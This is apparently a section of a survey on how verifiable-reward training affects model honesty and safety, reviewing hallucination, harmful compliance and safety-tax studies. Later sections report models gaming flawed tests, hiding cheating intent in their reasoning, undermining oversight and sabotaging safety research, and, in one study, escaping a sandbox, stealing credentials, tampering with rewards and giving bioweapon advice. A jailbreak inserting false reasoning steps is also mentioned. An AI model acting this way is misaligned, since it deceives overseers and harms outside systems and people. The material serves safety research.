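Preference learning is one component among several in Tülu 3, R1, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air, but how much it contributes varies greatly. After fine-tuning, the 8B version of Tülu 3 gained an average of 4.5 points across all tests, 4.1 of them from DPO. Rufus-Air uses preference-based rewards only in the last of its eight stages. DeepSeek-V4 uses rubrics for much of what preference-trained reward models used to do, so developers can apparently still aim to please users while relying much less on comparisons between answers.

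## What verifiable-reward training does to safety and honesty

Scores in mathematics, programming and helpfulness are weak evidence of whether a model admits ignorance, refuses dangerous requests or cheats. Two surveys of reasoning models cover these behaviors directly.

*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into risks, attacks and defenses. (These are not the Wang and colleagues whose rewritten survey appears in earlier sections.) The risks arise in ordinary use, for example when a model complies with a harmful request or misbehaves during a long task. The paper groups attacks by the attacker's goal, such as causing wrong answers or getting around the model's refusals. Defenses include further training, changes to how the model generates answers, and separate models that screen its inputs and outputs. The paper lists RLHF, DPO and GRPO as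 training methods for safety.

Much of the evidence in that survey comes from comparisons of finished models, such as R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. These models differ in pretraining, data and safety training, so the comparisons can't show what verifiable rewards contributed.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, pay more attention to causes. One of the paper's three main parts covers unintended behaviors: false statements, written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer, overthinking and unsafe answers. They blame reinforcement learning for all four, although some of their evidence on unsafe answers comes from distilled models, which learned by imitation. They cite two studies that disagree about false statements. In one, fine-tuning followed by RLVR reduced them, while either alone tended to increase them. In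 the other, reinforcement learning often increased them even after fine-tuning.

The general surveys cover these effects more briefly. Neither of the two large surveys from September 2025, by Zhang's and Liu's teams, has a chapter on safety, although some of the main experiments had been public for months. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), from the same month, has a section on how safety training weakens a model's other abilities.

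RLVR could make a model less safe in several ways. The reward may encourage unwanted behavior even when the verifier makes no mistakes, or a faulty verifier may reward cheating. Training could also leave a model's behavior unchanged but make its harmful answers more useful. These problems need different remedies, and many experiments address only one of them.

### Rewards that favor guessing

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested whether RLVR makes models less likely to admit when they don't know an answer. They used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer.

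The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In the original version of one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. If the problem doesn't give the starting number, the answer could be 7, from a list of 1 to 69, or 37, from a list of 27 to 44. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

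All four models refused such questions less often after training. On one set of 600 word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

This happens because, on an answerable problem, "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess that is right 5% of the time earns 0.05 on average. The model never trained on a problem where admitting ignorance earned anything. The harm came from the reward itself, since the verifier worked correctly and the model didn't cheat.

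Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. If a model can solve half of the answerable problems, the average rewards are

always answering: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

always saying "I don't know": 0.10

answering only the answerable problems: 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

The new reward therefore favors telling answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The table shows the results, in percent, after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems.

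| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, 2023 AMC (a school mathematics contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models learned to refuse, and the two instruction-tuned ones often learned within 50 training steps. Those two may already have been able to recognize many unanswerable questions. The smallest model needed 30% of its training problems to be unanswerable. Accuracy fell most on the AMC, which has only 40 problems, and usually by 5 points or less elsewhere.

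Even before RLVR reduced refusals, the models rarely refused, with average rates between 0 and 20%. The remedy's success is also less certain than the table suggests. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% in the third column, and none of the tests with answerable questions measured general knowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models still answered factual questions they could answer correctly.

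Tu and colleagues compared larger models on factual questions. They also measured calibration error, which is 0.30 for a model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time.

| Models compared | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on questions all compared models attempted | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B: instruct → distilled from R1 → trained with RL | 1,136 → 102 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.5% → 10.0% | 0.60 → 0.69 → 0.68 |
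| Qwen2.5-32B: the same three types | 2,492 → 76 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.5% → 17.1% | 0.59 → 0.64 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% | 0.50 → 0.32 |

The Qwen models distilled from R1 left about as few questions unanswered as those trained with reinforcement learning, so imitating a reasoning model can have the same effect as RLVR. R1 also answered far more questions than V3, and its accuracy on the additional questions was modest. But R1 was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both attempted, and its preference rewards may have contributed to this improvement. Tu and colleagues conclude that these side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

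### Harmful requests after reasoning training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and to three reasoning models made from it. An automated judge found harmful content in 16.7% of the original model's answers and in 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4% of the reasoning models' answers. The test counts mild offenses as well as dangerous ones; for example, one question asks for a Spanish swear word.

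The paper's introduction describes R1's reinforcement learning, but developers made all three reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about verifiable rewards, though they look like strong evidence against reasoning training.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR with fine-tuning on reasoning in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave 1,418 harmful prompts to six Qwen models trained with RLVR, two models fine-tuned on reasoning, and the starting model for each. One automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another decided whether each answer was harmful.

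| Training | Average change in harmfulness score | Change in share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.02 | −3.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.83 | +24.8 points |

The average fall in harmful answers after RLVR came entirely from two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that originally gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest test set. After RLVR, the two versions still gave harmful answers to 53% and 38% of them. For the other four models, the published scores imply that harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points.

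The share of harmful answers rose most in a 32-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics with RLVR, from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest set. Two fine-tuned models with the same starting point reached 27.5% and 50.3%. RLVR did much less damage than fine-tuning, but the rise means that "maintains safety guardrails" is too strong a claim for this model. The fine-tuned models were trained on different data, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

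The paper also argues mathematically that favoring successful reasoning paths doesn't change a model's average safety if success and safety are independent. It treats the model as choosing among paths, each with a chance of success g and a chance of being safe. The ideal result of RLVR with a drift penalty follows the formula behind DPO, with g as the reward, so paths that succeed more often become more probable. Suppose half of the paths succeed, and 90% of both successful and failing paths are safe. If training keeps only the successful paths, safety stays at 90%. If instead 80% of successful paths and all failing paths are safe, the same training lowers safety from 90% to 80%.

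The argument therefore depends on the independence assumption, which Cho and colleagues don't establish for real models. They also derive a limit on the change in safety that holds without independence, but it can be too loose to be useful. For example, if training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 100% by dropping the failing paths, the limit allows safety to change by up to 100 percentage points.

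The proof also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the main way RLVR could affect safety, which is by changing parameters that the model uses for both mathematics and dangerous requests.

Reasoning models can still be among the safest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models. The paper attributes this to their ability to reason and reflect. But they may also have had better safety training, and comparing finished models can't separate the two effects. The paper also warns that post-training and distillation may weaken safety.

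### What safety training costs

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the safety of their reasoning models. They fine-tuned each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One dataset had brief, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and the other had long reasoning. These are the results for s1.1-32B, the model with the highest harmful score, in percent:

| Stage | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
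|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After training on brief refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After training on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the brief refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Five passes through examples with hardly any thinking may have trained it to think less in general. Training on the longer refusals lowered its reasoning score by 7 points instead of 31, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

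The September 2025 trustworthiness survey defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training. The loss varies too much for that definition. With the longer refusals, a model distilled from R1 lost only about 1 point on graduate-level science questions. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer.

Later work tries to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as any fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so the tax can be zero. Its method first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and trains on them with several verifiable rewards.

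### More ability with the same conduct

A more capable model can do more harm even if it complies with harmful requests at the same rate. Suppose a model complies with 10% of such requests both before and after training, but the instructions it gives would work 20% of the time before training and 60% afterward. The share of requests that receive a usable harmful answer then rises from 2% to 6%. A test that counts only refusals would not detect this increase.

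Wang, Liu and colleagues report that when reasoning models give unsafe answers, the answers tend to be more detailed and more harmful than those of other models, particularly on financial crime, terrorism and violence. Their survey attributes this to the models' greater abilities. It also describes tests in which o1-preview and R1 often got around the rules of a difficult task when they couldn't succeed fairly. A weaker model might be just as willing to do this but fail to find a way, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning training made the models less scrupulous.

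Greater ability can also make a model safer. In experiments that the same survey cites, giving models more time to think made attacks less likely to succeed. But attackers have learned to exploit the reasoning. One attack cut refusal rates from 98% to under 2% by inserting false reasoning steps.

### When cheating spreads

If the verifier has a flaw, RLVR can reward a model for cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this cheating can have effects far beyond the task. They trained models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. The models had learned about the cheats from their instructions or from specially written documents.

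*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to misconduct in unrelated situations.

Of the remedies the Anthropic team tested, "inoculation prompting" was the most reliable. It uses training instructions that describe cheating as acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't develop the wider misbehavior. This suggests that cheating leads to wider misbehavior because the model associates it with bad conduct, and that the model learns less of this association when the instructions permit cheating.

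Anthropic's models and training tasks were private, so others had to rebuild the experiment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, used four public models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the instructions described the cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most training runs.

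The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. One version of Olmo 7B did so in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5 to 5.5% of trials on three other tests. In one setting, the largest model behaved significantly better after training. Jose and Stastny note that this team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

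Golechha and colleagues also found that the drift penalty could make cheating harder to detect. With a stronger penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, its chain of thought openly discussed cheating, but the model misbehaved more on other tests.

Jose and Stastny obtained a clearer replication with Llama-3.3-70B. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct solution would fail and cheating was the surest way to earn the reward. After 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. These models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten misconduct measures. Models trained on corrected tests, or with inoculation prompts, scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

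They also tried to prevent the spread by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, the four runs with these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher, and so worse, than the five runs without them. This would happen by chance once in 126 times. A model's stated attitude to cheating therefore poorly predicted how training would change the model.

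*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can appear to work while only hiding misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

### Cheating at larger scale

Both replications used models that had been told about flaws or taught them in advance, and none of the models had more than 120 billion parameters. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues reported a test closer to commercial training. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own training tasks that they knew to be exploitable.

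In simulated security tests, the model escaped its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

The misconduct was narrower than in the November 2025 study. The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't raise the score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, whereas the models in the earlier study had sabotaged safety research.

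OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that infers what its grader rewards and pursues that instead of what its designers intended. Such a model might seek high scores for their own sake, or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Ordinary safety tests may miss either kind, because good behavior earns high scores on them too. Qi and colleagues found that standard evaluations showed little sign of a problem with their model.

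A model's chain of thought can help detect cheating. Hu and colleagues report that models often reveal their intention to cheat when cheating takes several steps of reasoning, but frequently don't when it is simple. Penalizing such thoughts during training can reduce cheating, though penalizing them too heavily may teach a model to hide its intentions.

### Can models manipulate rule-based rewards?

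These results qualify the statement by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues that rule-based rewards resist manipulation. The statement is fair for a program that compares a number with an answer key, because a model can't raise its score with a confident tone or a longer answer, as it might with a learned reward model.

Programming is different because the verifier runs code that the model wrote, so the model can influence the test as well as the answer. Even though the verifier's rule is fixed, the environment it runs in can have flaws.

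The experiments don't show how often this happens in normal training, because most of them used flaws that the researchers had introduced or selected. But Anthropic found 80 exploitable tasks among its own, so the flaws also occur outside experiments.

A reward that resists manipulation can also be unsafe. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, no model manipulated anything, but the reward still encouraged guessing. Using a different set of problems helped, but a more secure verifier wouldn't have.

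Exploitable rewards are now a practical problem for developers. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It said it was repairing or removing tasks that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Qi and colleagues tentatively name reward hacking as a plausible contributor to such incidents, but their evidence comes from a model they deliberately trained on flawed tasks.
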